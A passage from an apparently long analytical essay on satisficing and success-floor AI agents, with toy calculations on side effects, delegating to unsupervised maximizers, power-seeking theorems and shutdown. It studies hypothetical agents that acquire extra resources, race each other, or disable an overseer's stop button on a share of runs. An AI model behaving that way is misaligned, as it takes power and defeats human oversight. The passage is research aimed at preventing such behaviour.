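If every action uses something up, cost can't fall below zero, so a shortcut can't save the agent more than the job would otherwise have cost. This limits what the agent gains from a harmful shortcut, but not the harm the shortcut does. The limit disappears if the designer measures cost as net spending, because an agent that can earn money can keep lowering its cost by earning more.

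In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Stuart Armstrong argues that the usual definitions of a satisficer allow many pathological behaviors, as well as the behavior people often have in mind, which is doing the minimum and leaving the rest of the world alone. A commenter proposed an agent that minimizes effort and negative side effects subject to a threshold on the result, which is close to a success-constrained agent. To adjust the light in a room, such an agent would try the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun.

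Another commenter replied that this picture assumes disrupting the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips takes about as much effort as making ten paperclips and killing everyone, the agent might do either. Armstrong agreed that this was the problem. His post also suggests testing the agent by giving it hypothetical destructive powers that take no effort to use and seeing whether it would use them. A success-constrained agent fails this test whenever using the powers would lower its cost even slightly.

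### Effort, time and change to the world

Suppose a robot must carry a parcel across a park with a floor of 0.98. It has three plans, each of which succeeds with probability 0.98:

| Plan | Robot's own effort | Minutes | Ground damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round by the path | 6 | 40 | 0 m² |
| Race across the flower beds | 9 | 10 | 8 m² |
| Send a van that clears its own way | 1 | 25 | 20 m² |

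A robot that minimizes its own effort sends the van, one that minimizes time races across the flower beds, and one that minimizes damage takes the path.

An agent that minimizes time will use any amount of fuel, money or other people's property to finish a second earlier. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* described an agent that maximizes until it meets some criterion and then stops, but conceded that people usually want results quickly, which makes the agent very similar to a maximizer again.

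Minimizing change to the world comes closest to what a safety-minded designer wants, but change is hard to define. If the robot compares the park with how it looked that morning, it has a reason to stop the gardeners from digging. If it compares the world with how it would have been without the robot, it has a reason to undo the effects of its own success, such as the recovery of a patient whose medicine was in the parcel.

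A designer could add the three measures together, but that requires exchange rates between them, and avoiding such rates was one reason for using a floor. A cap on damage needs no exchange rate. However, if the robot minimizes effort and may damage 2 m² on average, it can send the van one day in ten and take the path otherwise. This lowers its average effort from 6 to 5.5 but wrecks 20 m² of ground on the days it sends the van. A cap on the damage from each trip would prevent that.

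*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent that ranks low impact above its task and pursues the task only among the options with the least impact. With that ranking, the delivery robot would take the path. But if taking the path did even slight damage, the robot would stay at home.

### When failure is cheap

A robot that breaks down at the first corner has used little battery and little time, and may have damaged nothing. Early failures therefore look cheap by all three measures. Roche and colleagues show how this can make an agent choose a plan that is worse in every way that matters to its operator:

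| | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cost of a successful run | 20 | 25 |
| Cost of a failed run | none fail | 5, plus a penalty of 10 |
| Expected cost | 20 | 19 |

The risky plan fails more often and costs more when it works, but its expected cost is lower (0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19) because most of its runs end early.

With a floor of 0.9, the agent can't always take the risky plan, but it can take it one time in six. Its success probability is then 5/6 + 0.4/6 = 0.9, and its expected cost is 19.83, still below 20. Roche and colleagues conclude that a limit on failures "limits this effect but does not eliminate it". The floor restricts how often the agent can fail, but each failure still lowers its cost. The bias disappears only if the floor is 1 or the penalty is high enough (above about 11.7 in this example).

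Raising the penalty can make the floor irrelevant, though. In one test problem, an agent with a penalty of 100 always reached the goal, whatever its floor. With a penalty of 50, it reached the goal about 94 percent of the time even when the floor was 0.15.

Roche and colleagues instead count cost only over successful runs. The safe plan then has a cost of 20 and the risky one 25, so the agent takes the safe plan. They argue that this suits an operator of firefighting drones, who cares how often and how fast drones arrive and gets nothing from a flight that ends in a crash after ten seconds.

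The new measure makes planning harder because it is a ratio, the total cost of successful runs divided by the probability of success. The planning method starts with a guess at the average cost of a success. It subtracts the guess from the cost of each successful run, finds the plan with the lowest expected total that meets the floor, and replaces the guess with that plan's average. It repeats this until the guess stops changing. The agent must also track its cost so far, because the best action can depend on it. The method assumes whole-number costs and a fixed budget, and a run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure.

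They tested the method on 16 problems with 20 floors each. In nine problems, a vehicle crosses a grid where any move may puncture a tire, and the safer route, which has spare tires, is longer. In the other seven, an agent can cross a river by a bridge or risk being swept toward a waterfall. The table shows how much the cost of successful runs fell, averaged over the floors, compared with a planner that always puts success first.

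| Problems | Floor plus a failure penalty | Cost counted only over successes |
|---|---|---|
| Tires | 0 to 7 percent | 10 to 23 percent |
| River | 0 to 40 percent | 23 to 50 percent |

Roche and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the new method, since neither of the other planners tries to minimize this measure. Some of the savings also depend on very low floors. In one tire problem with a floor of 0.02, successful runs cost 28.4 with the new method and 39.8 with the penalty method, but both methods failed 98 percent of the time. The planner that put success first always arrived, at a cost of 47.1.

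If the average cost counts only successful runs, the agent no longer gains from failing at low cost, but it does gain from failing on runs where success would have a high cost. Suppose a drone's flight takes 10 minutes on calm days and 30 on windy days, and the two are equally common. If the drone always completes the flight, its average is 20 minutes. If it only has to succeed 90% of the time, it can abandon a fifth of its windy flights and lower the average over successful flights to (0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 30)/0.9, or about 18.9 minutes.

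The duality argument still holds under this change of measure. In the drone example, the constrained plan is also optimal for a maximizer that earns 30 minus the flight time for each success and nothing for a failure. Neither agent counts anything that happens on a failed flight. That may be acceptable to the drone's operator, but not to someone whose property is damaged when the drone crashes.

### Getting someone else to do the work

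If only the agent's own effort counts, the cheapest plan may be to build another agent. Suppose a robot with a floor of 0.98 can do a job itself, write a helper program that also stops at the floor, or launch a program that maximizes the probability of success:

| Plan | Probability of success | Robot's own effort | Total resources used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the job itself | 0.98 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
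| Write a limited helper | 0.98 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Launch a success maximizer | 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

The robot launches the maximizer, except on the 2 percent of jobs it can skip. If its cost included everything used as a result of its actions, it would do the job itself. The designer would also have to decide when to stop counting costs, because the maximizer might keep running after the job is done.

A priced maximizer that counted only its own effort would launch the same program at any price above 0.1, so the floor doesn't cause the problem, though it doesn't prevent it either.

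Armstrong made a similar argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* about an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach some level. Expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer of that utility in the world as with only a satisficer. A satisficer that has found a workable plan could therefore turn itself into a maximizer, which would then carry out the plan. If the plan is complicated and the change is simple, this is the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers very carefully rule this out.

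Several commenters objected that a satisficer has no reason to change if it already meets its target. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would by itself meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not. If both options meet the floor, a success-constrained agent changes itself only when that has the lower cost, as launching the maximizer does in the table. Armstrong's argument doesn't settle whether a maximizer is easier to build than a limited helper, which is an empirical question.

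One commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally, a contestant on a game show, is content with an average of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. After winning the toss she would accept the 9, so her average before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. If she turned herself into a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for 10 and average 9.

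Sally runs into difficulty because she re-imposes her target after the toss. If the target were fixed at the start, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to change herself. Other commenters noticed this too, and Armstrong took it to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. One commenter replied that it could still use its own tie-breaking rule to choose among all the strategies that meet the target. A success-constrained agent with a floor set at the start breaks ties by minimizing cost.

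Another objection was that an agent with several targets can't safely become a maximizer of one quantity, since that could ruin the others. Armstrong answered that the agent could combine the targets into one by tracking whichever has the smallest surplus. That works, but a maximizer of the smallest surplus can't neglect any target. If the robot in the park had a cap on damage as well as a floor on success, the maximizer it launched would need to respect both. The commenter added that the more things the targets cover, the harder it is to meet them all while neglecting something important that they leave out.

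One commenter thought Armstrong had focused on the wrong danger. A satisficer might not turn itself into a maximizer, but it could build one to gather resources, and that maximizer might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had met its goal. Another commenter argued that a rule against building maximizers wouldn't be enough, because a self-copying paperclip machine could be extremely dangerous without maximizing anything.

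### Agents with a floor and no cost

Removing the cost and keeping only the success floor removes the agent's incentive to save regardless of the consequences. The duality argument still technically matches this floor-only agent to a maximizer, but the match doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. Every plan has a cost of zero, so the lower bound from a price λ is the smallest value of λ·(p − P(π)) over all plans π. If some plan exceeds the floor, this value is negative at every positive price, so the best price is zero. At a price of zero, every plan ties, including those that miss the floor. At any positive price, a maximizer pushes the probability of success as high as it can.

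The agent's behavior depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. AtLeastProb, for example, takes the first acceptable plan it finds, so its search order matters. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* worried that accepting more plans would allow more harmful side effects. If only two of a plan's ten features matter for the goal, the other eight can take extreme values without affecting the result, and an agent that settles for less than the best result has even more freedom.

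A learning agent can also pursue a target without minimizing anything. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by how far its results exceed or fall short of a target. Suppose the agent has taken action A on 80 percent of trials and exceeded the target by 0.1, and has taken B on 20 percent and exceeded it by 0.2. A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.04, so the agent stays with A even though B is better.

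If both actions fall short by those same amounts, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so the agent switches to B, the worse action. As B's share of trials grows, its score falls and the agent switches again. The paper reports that exploration doesn't settle when the target is too high. An unreachable target can therefore keep an agent switching between actions forever, even if it has no cost to minimize.

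### Passing a target forward

The SatisfIA project gives its agents a target range and a method for staying within it over many steps. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, explain the simplest version of this method with a household robot that must bring home a set number of apples on average. The robot can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

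Suppose the target is an average of 2.5 apples. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It works out the lowest and highest average number of apples that it can still get after each action.
2. It sets a target for each action. If 2.5 lies within the action's range, the target stays at 2.5. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest end of the range.
3. It picks two actions, one with a target at or below 2.5 and one with a target at or above 2.5, and randomizes between them so that the average is 2.5.
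4. After acting, it sees where it has ended up and moves its target to the same relative position in the new range.

| Action | Possible averages | Target for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the agent picks walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, for an average of 2.5. If it picks staying at home and the bus, it always takes the bus, because the bus can match the target on its own. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the agent reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. If the bus is late, the new target is zero, so the average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

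We can apply this to a success rate by counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The algorithm then works like setting a minimum success rate at the start, with a separate target for each branch.

An agent could match the average much more crudely by tossing a coin at the start and either maximizing or minimizing for the whole run. Heitzig and colleagues warn that this would be catastrophic for some goals. An agent asked to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial average might randomly cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

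Heitzig and colleagues' own algorithm avoids this most of the time, but it still calculates a maximizing and a minimizing policy to find the ends of each action's range. If the agent picks an action whose range doesn't contain the target, it follows one of those two policies from then on. For example, after walking to the market with a target of 3, it buys as few apples as it can. They suggest replacing the two extreme policies with more moderate ones.

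*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, by Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and Joss Oliver, extends the method to several measures at once. A designer might ask for at least a 0.98 chance of delivering the parcel and at most a 0.001 chance of hitting a pedestrian. The acceptable combinations form a convex set.

At each step, the agent may choose one action by any rule the designer likes. It then picks a few balancing actions that move the expected results in different directions. For each of these actions, it shifts the acceptable set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what the action can achieve. It then chooses probabilities that keep the average inside the original set and give the freely chosen action as much probability as possible. After acting, it shifts and shrinks the set again to fit the new situation.

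Because the set can shrink, a target of "at least 0.98" may later become a range whose upper end is below the best achievable result. The agent then has to avoid maximizing, whereas an ordinary satisficer could still maximize. The guarantee holds only if the original target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

### Do safety criteria bring optimization back?

Safety criteria can guide the agent's free choice of action. Dima and colleagues suggest several, including how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it broke down or wanted to cause disorder. Another is how far the agent departs from a default policy, which it might learn by watching people do similar tasks. Launching a success maximizer would score badly on this criterion if people doing similar tasks never launch one.

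If the agent always took the action with the lowest danger score, it would be minimizing a cost again and would exploit any gap in the criteria. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against letting the criteria determine the action completely. Their agent chooses at random among the acceptable actions, with probability proportional to e^(−βg), where g is the action's combined danger score. When β is zero, all acceptable actions are equally likely. As β rises, the agent comes closer to always picking the action with the lowest score.

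They argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That depends on how many of the acceptable actions are harmful. Suppose one agent has one safe action that scores 1 and a thousand dangerous actions that each score 5. Another has nine safe actions that each score 1 and one dangerous action that fools the criteria and scores 0.9.

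| β | Danger chosen, 1 safe and 1,000 dangerous actions | Danger chosen, 9 safe actions and 1 that fools the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 10.9% |
| 5 | less than 0.001% | 15.5% |
| 50 | practically never | 94.3% |

With too little optimization, the agent is likely to choose one of the thousand dangerous actions, and with too much, it chooses the one that exploits a flaw in the criteria. At a β of 5, it does fairly well in both cases, which a strict minimizer can't do. But that value works only because of the scores in this example, and a designer wouldn't know in advance how far apart the scores of safe and dangerous actions will be.

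This agent can still be called an optimizer, because its probabilities are the ones that minimize the average danger score minus 1/β times the entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. But entropy depends on the whole set of probabilities, so the agent isn't simply maximizing the expected value of a score given to each action. An agent that did that would never have a reason to randomize. Randomizing makes the agent less likely to exploit a small error in the criteria, but it doesn't help with a harm that none of them measures. If two actions have the same score and only one does such harm, the agent is equally likely to choose either.

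## Does a success floor weaken the incentive to gain power?

Suppose a delivery robot can deliver a parcel on its own battery with probability 0.96 at a cost of 5. It can also take control of extra vehicles and charging stations first, which raises the probability to 0.999 and the total cost to 7. Skipping the job costs nothing. In a second version, the extra resources make the job easier, so the total cost is 4.5 instead of 7. The table shows the share of jobs on which each agent acquires the resources.

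| Agent | Total cost with the resources is 7 | Total cost with the resources is 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Floor of 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Floor of 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Price of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Price of 100 | 1 | 1 |

When acquiring the resources brings the total cost to 7, an agent with a floor of 0.96 leaves them alone, because the plain route costs less and already meets the floor. A priced maximizer also leaves them alone at any price between about 5.2 and 51. Above that range, the extra 0.039 of success is worth the extra cost of 2. At a price of 100, for example, the plain route scores 91 and acquiring the resources scores 92.9.

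The plain route's success rate of 0.96 is below a floor of 0.99. To meet the floor, the agent has to acquire the resources on about 77 percent of its jobs (0.96 + 0.039q = 0.99, so q ≈ 0.77). Skipping the other 23 percent is less reassuring if the resources last. An agent that randomizes independently on each job and keeps whatever it acquires has a 99 percent chance of holding the resources by its third job.

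When the resources lower the cost to 4.5, even a very low floor doesn't remove the incentive to acquire them. An agent with a floor of 0.5 acquires them on half of its jobs and skips the rest. If it couldn't skip jobs, it would acquire them every time.

Let V₀(p) be the lowest cost of meeting a floor p without the extra resources, and let V(p) be the lowest cost when the agent may use them. If no plan without them meets the floor, V₀(p) is infinite. The agent has a reason to acquire the resources when V(p) is lower than V₀(p), either because it can't meet the floor without them or because they lower the cost of meeting it.

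Resources can lower cost in less obvious ways. If they raised the total cost of a job from 5 to 5.1, an agent with a floor of 0.96 would still want them, because with them it could skip about 4 percent of its jobs and lower its average cost to 4.9. Resources that raise the cost of a single job can also lower the total cost of many. Suppose the total of 7 is 3 to acquire the resources and 4 to do the job with them. Ten jobs then cost 43 with the resources and 50 without. An agent that plans all ten jobs together acquires them even though its floor never requires it.

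### What the power-seeking theorems count

This example has a single known goal. Turner and colleagues' theorems of 2021 concern what agents would do under most goals. In their model, an agent earns a reward in each state it visits, and later rewards count for less. They measure the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

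Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state has a power of 1/2, the average reward of one state. An agent that can choose between two final states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. With nine final states, its power is 0.9.

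The theorems compare states by relabeling them. If the options available from one state include a relabeled copy of the options available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most assignments of rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains that "most" refers to a count of permutations. We take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the results favor each option.

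*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that an agent doesn't have to be a maximizer to tend to seek power. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer picks a fruit in four of them, and an agent that minimizes utility also picks a fruit in four.

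They also consider a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes above a threshold. With a threshold of 3, two outcomes are always acceptable. The satisficer always picks a fruit in the two assignments where the ghost is worth 0, and is equally likely to pick a fruit or the ghost in the other four. It therefore never favors the ghost, though it favors the fruit less often than a maximizer does.

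Averaged over all six assignments, however, the maximizer, the minimizer, the satisficer and an agent that picks at random all choose a fruit two-thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes are fruit and none of these rules treats an outcome differently based on its name. We can learn from the count how many options survival leaves open, but almost nothing about how hard an agent tries.

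### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this result *retargetability*. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the parameter that determines what a decision rule aims for, such as a list of utilities. The rule is retargetable from A to B if a single reshuffling turns every θ that favors A into one that favors B. It is n-fold retargetable if n different reshufflings do this and no two of them ever produce the same parameter. Their main theorem is that if a rule is n-fold retargetable, then among the reshuffled versions of any θ, at least n times as many favor B as favor A.

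A utility maximizer playing Pac-Man is twofold retargetable. If the ghost has the highest utility, swapping its utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent choose that fruit instead. An agent that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing the utilities doesn't affect what it does.

A wider choice of outcomes strengthens the tendency. If one path offers 500 times as many options as another in the required sense, at least 500 times as many reshuffled utility functions favor the first path as the second. Turner writes in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that "a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking" as the power at stake increases.

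Retargetability also depends on the learning algorithm's skill. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an older algorithm never leaves the first room. Rewards for objects in other rooms can't change what it learns, because it never reaches them. Swapping the reward for a key in the first room with the reward for a sword elsewhere can make a better explorer leave. They conclude that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and they speculate that such methods will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

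### Does the theorem cover a success-constrained agent?

A floor-only agent that picks at random among acceptable plans is a satisficer in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. Its utility is the probability of success and its threshold is the floor, so their theorem applies to it.

Adding a cost makes it harder to check whether the theorem applies. The proof covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of its options, but a success-constrained agent considers both the probability of success and the cost of each option. We therefore have to go back to the definition, and the answer depends on what we reshuffle.

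Suppose we move success and cost together, so that each outcome's two numbers stay paired. In the Pac-Man example:

1. Start with any parameter for which the constrained agent is more likely to choose the ghost than a fruit. The ghost's probability must then be above one half.
2. Swap the ghost's pair of numbers with the cherry's. The agent looks only at the numbers, so it now chooses the cherry with the probability that the ghost had before. A fruit is now more likely than the ghost.
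3. Swap the ghost's pair with the apple's instead. The apple now has a probability above one half.
4. Compare the results. No parameter makes both the cherry and the apple more likely than not, so the two swaps never produce the same parameter.

The rule is therefore twofold retargetable, like the maximizer, provided that its tie-breaking doesn't depend on the options' names. The theorem still applies when the agent filters the options by a floor before minimizing cost. A fallback rule that specifies a particular action could stop the theorem from applying, but only when no option meets the floor.

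In practice, though, costs don't change with the goal. Distance and fuel prices stay the same when someone gives a robot a new destination. Suppose a robot can reach a nearby site at a cost of 1 or, after acquiring extra resources, either of two distant sites at a cost of 3. The robot always reaches the site it heads for, and its success floor is 0.9.

| Sites that count as success | Where the robot usually goes | Does it acquire the resources? |
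|---|---|---|
| Nearby | nearby | no |
| Distant 1 | distant 1 | yes |
| Distant 2 | distant 2 | yes |
| Nearby or distant 1 | nearby | no |
| Nearby or distant 2 | nearby | no |
| Distant 1 or distant 2 | either distant site | yes |

When only one site counts as success, the robot acquires the resources for two goals out of three, as we would expect from the theorem. When two sites count, it acquires them for only one goal out of three, and the rule isn't retargetable. If a goal accepts both the nearby site and the first distant one, swapping those two sites leaves the goal unchanged, so the robot still goes to the nearby site. Every other way of rearranging the sites also leaves some goal for which the robot stays nearby.

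A priced maximizer with the same fixed costs also fails the test, because it prefers the nearby site whenever that site counts. So the fixed cost, not the floor, is why the theorem doesn't apply to the agent.

The floor has an effect of its own when the nearby site is almost good enough. Suppose a visit to any site counts as success, but a visit to the nearby one achieves its purpose with probability 0.95, while a visit to a distant one always does. The constrained agent still goes to the nearby site, but a maximizer with a price above 40 acquires the resources. A floor thus lets an agent pursue more goals without extra power.

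### Does counting goals predict behavior?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't support the fears people base on it. Many agents may find power useful without pursuing it, and those that pursue some power may stop far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek extreme power. The 2021 theorems don't show this, because the claim that agents would take resources from others is only a conjecture.

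Thorstad also criticizes the counting itself, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. His 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* calls reshuffling "motivationally inert". Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reshuffling a decent person's values over these options would favor a crime, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one.

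In another of his examples, an agent can permanently enter Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same count most reward functions would send the agent there to do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If that is right, giving agents a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. But if the agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, which also weakens the original argument.

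These objections seem right about what the count can establish by itself. A delivery robot with any floor above zero won't enter Dreamland, because it can't deliver parcels there, and we know this from its goal without counting anything. But the objections don't show that the robot is safe. The cost curve in the opening example gives it a reason to acquire resources regardless of how many other goals it might have had.

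The dispute is therefore mostly about agents whose goals we don't know. Turner and Tadepalli had suggested that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, which would make the reshuffled goals real possibilities. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument. He also doubts that capable systems will end up with such extreme goals. In the 2026 paper, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence of moral understanding, but a model's answers in a conversation are weak evidence of how it would act as an agent.

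*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a partial answer for expected-utility maximizers. It defines power as access to a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation extends the other's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even if getting there requires some sacrifice or risk.

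A success-constrained agent would also want that last kind of power, because an extension in every direction includes lower-cost ways of reaching the same probability of success. In the opening example, resources that raise the total cost to 7 allow a higher probability of success but no lower-cost plan, so an agent with a floor of 0.96 can ignore them.

The 2025 paper's proof that power can't always be ranked uses a case like this one. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another kind raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/6 each.

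| Outcomes that count as success | No power | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the four | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One of the four | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

A maximizer that is easy to please prefers the power to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the power to improve the good one. With a success floor of 0.8, the easily pleased agent could use either power and would take whichever was easier to get, but it would need neither if the floor were 0.75.

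The paper says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be enough to worry about. But it doesn't claim that real agents will have anything like random goals. Thorstad's main question is therefore still open, because the answer depends on how training affects an agent's goals.

### How often and how much

The theorems concern how many possible goals lead an agent to seek power. They don't address how much power the agent will take once it has started, and a floor makes a clearer difference to that amount.

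Suppose the robot fails on 4 percent of its jobs, and each unit of extra resources halves that rate. The units don't help the robot in any other way, and it can't randomize. The table shows how many units it acquires.

| Agent | A unit costs 0.3 | A unit costs 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.99 | 2 | 2 |
| Floor of 0.999999 | 16 | 16 |
| Price of 20 | 1 | 8 |
| Price of 100 | 3 | 10 |

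Two units reduce the failure rate to 1 percent, so an agent with a floor of 0.99 stops there at either cost. As with the repeated checks on a parcel, lower costs affect only the maximizers, and a floor close to 1 is no longer a useful limit. The limit also disappears if units reduce the agent's total cost, because the agent then keeps acquiring them until another unit would not reduce it further.

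### Charging for power

A designer might try to discourage the agent from gaining power by adding a penalty to its cost whenever it does. In the version of the first example where the resources lower the total cost to 4.5, an agent with a floor of 0.96 leaves them alone once the penalty exceeds about 0.7. For a maximizer with a price of 100, the penalty has to exceed 4.4.

With a floor of 0.99, no finite charge can stop the agent from acquiring the resources on at least 77 percent of its jobs, because no plan that acquires them less often meets the floor. A charge can therefore remove the incentive to gain power to reduce cost, but not the need to gain power to meet a demanding floor. For the charge to work, the designer has to set a floor that the plain route can meet, or cap what the agent may spend on meeting it.

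The penalty also has to measure power correctly. Turner's thesis develops one method, *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. An agent that takes control of every charging station in town becomes better able to do many other things, so it is penalized even if nobody thought to forbid this. The method produced cautious behavior in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Turner says it reduces an agent's impact but doesn't reliably prevent power-seeking.

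Thorstad makes a related point about an older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent strips resources from one region of the universe whenever it gains more elsewhere than it loses in that region. He argues that designers could give the region where people live a high weight, or limit how much utility the agent can gain elsewhere. A floor resembles the second remedy, because the agent gains nothing from success above the floor. The remedy is incomplete because the agent can still gain by stripping the region if doing so lowers its cost or if it hasn't yet reached its floor.

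### Competition from other agents

Other agents can make power harder to acquire and also more necessary. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that power isn't always scarce. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's gain in power is partly another's loss. The paper adds that seeking power is usually risky in a world of many strong agents.

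The added risk and expense matter to a success-constrained agent only if it can meet its floor another way. Suppose two robots compete for the same roads, and each unit of resources one acquires halves its own failure rate and doubles the other's. With equal resources, each fails 4 percent of the time.

If both robots have a floor of 0.96, neither needs to acquire anything. If both have a floor of 0.99, each must stay two units ahead of the other, which they can't both do. Whenever one robot reaches its floor, it pushes the other below its own. If their fallback rule is to keep maximizing the probability of success, they have no natural point at which to stop acquiring more.

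Two maximizers with a price of 100 would also race. When a unit costs 0.3, each wants to be three units ahead. But neither will choose a plan that costs more than 100, so one of them eventually gives up. For a race between constrained agents to end, they need a separate limit on spending, or floors low enough for both to meet at the same time.

Choosing a floor for a single agent is difficult because whether the floor is modest depends on what other agents do. For example, a robot with a success floor of 0.96 needs no extra resources while the other robot has none. If the other robot acquires two units, the first robot's failure rate rises to 16 percent, and it must also acquire two units to meet the same floor.

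## Does a success floor make an agent accept shutdown and correction?

For most goals, shutdown counts as failure, and a success floor allows some failures. An agent that succeeds more often than its floor requires might therefore leave its off switch alone, since it could still meet the floor if people occasionally shut it down.

Suppose a robot always succeeds at its task, at negligible cost, unless an overseer presses a stop button. The overseer presses it with probability q. Before starting, the robot can disable the button at a cost of d.

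A priced maximizer gains λq and loses d by disabling the button, so it does so whenever λq exceeds d. A success-constrained agent leaves the button alone if its probability of success without disabling it, 1 − q, meets its floor p. Otherwise it has to disable the button on some share r of its runs, which raises its probability of success to 1 − q + qr. The smallest share that meets the floor is r = (p − 1 + q)/q, which doesn't depend on d.

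| Chance that the overseer presses the button | Price of 20 | Floor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | disables it if d is below 0.8 | leaves it alone |
| 0.2 | disables it if d is below 4 | disables it on 75 percent of runs, at any d |
| 0.5 | disables it if d is below 10 | disables it on 90 percent of runs, at any d |

The constrained agent is safer when people rarely intervene. When they intervene often, the maximizer can be safer, because making the button hard to disable can deter it but not the constrained agent. If disabling the button is permanent, an agent in the middle row has a 98 percent chance of having disabled it by its third run.

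The constrained agent resists when q is high, which is worrying because people press the button more often when they have more reason to. Ordinary failures also lower the q that the agent will tolerate. If the task fails 4 percent of the time for other reasons, a floor of 0.95 allows a q of only about 0.01.

With the shadow price capped, as described earlier, the robot disables the button only when both of the other agents would. For a floor of 0.95 and a cap of 20, it does so only if q is above 0.05 and d is below 20q.

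### Why a general theorem doesn't apply

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) analyzes a similar choice. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably choose to prevent people from pressing the button, and one that prefers to be off will reliably choose to get them to press it.

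This theorem doesn't apply to the constrained agent, because the agent violates a condition called Better Chances. Under this condition, an agent that prefers one outcome to another must also prefer gambles that make the better outcome more likely. With a floor of 0.95, the robot prefers certain success to certain shutdown, but it is indifferent between a 4 percent and a 1 percent chance of shutdown, because both meet the floor at the same cost. Ignoring an improvement that one doesn't need isn't obviously foolish, though Thornley calls the condition "a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty".

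This escape works only while the agent has room above its floor. Given a choice between a 20 percent and a 4 percent chance of shutdown, the robot strictly prefers the 4 percent chance and will give something up to get it. Thornley also proves that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to control the shutdown button later. How much the constrained agent will sacrifice depends on whether its floor requires it to control the button.

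### Waiting until the overseer acts

So far the robot has had to decide before it knew whether the overseer would intervene. Suppose it can instead watch the overseer and disable the button at the last moment. The table shows how often it resists once the overseer reaches for the button.

| Agent | q = 0.04 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 20 | always, if d is below 20 | always, if d is below 20 |
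| Floor of 0.95, set at the start | never | 75 percent of the time, at any d |
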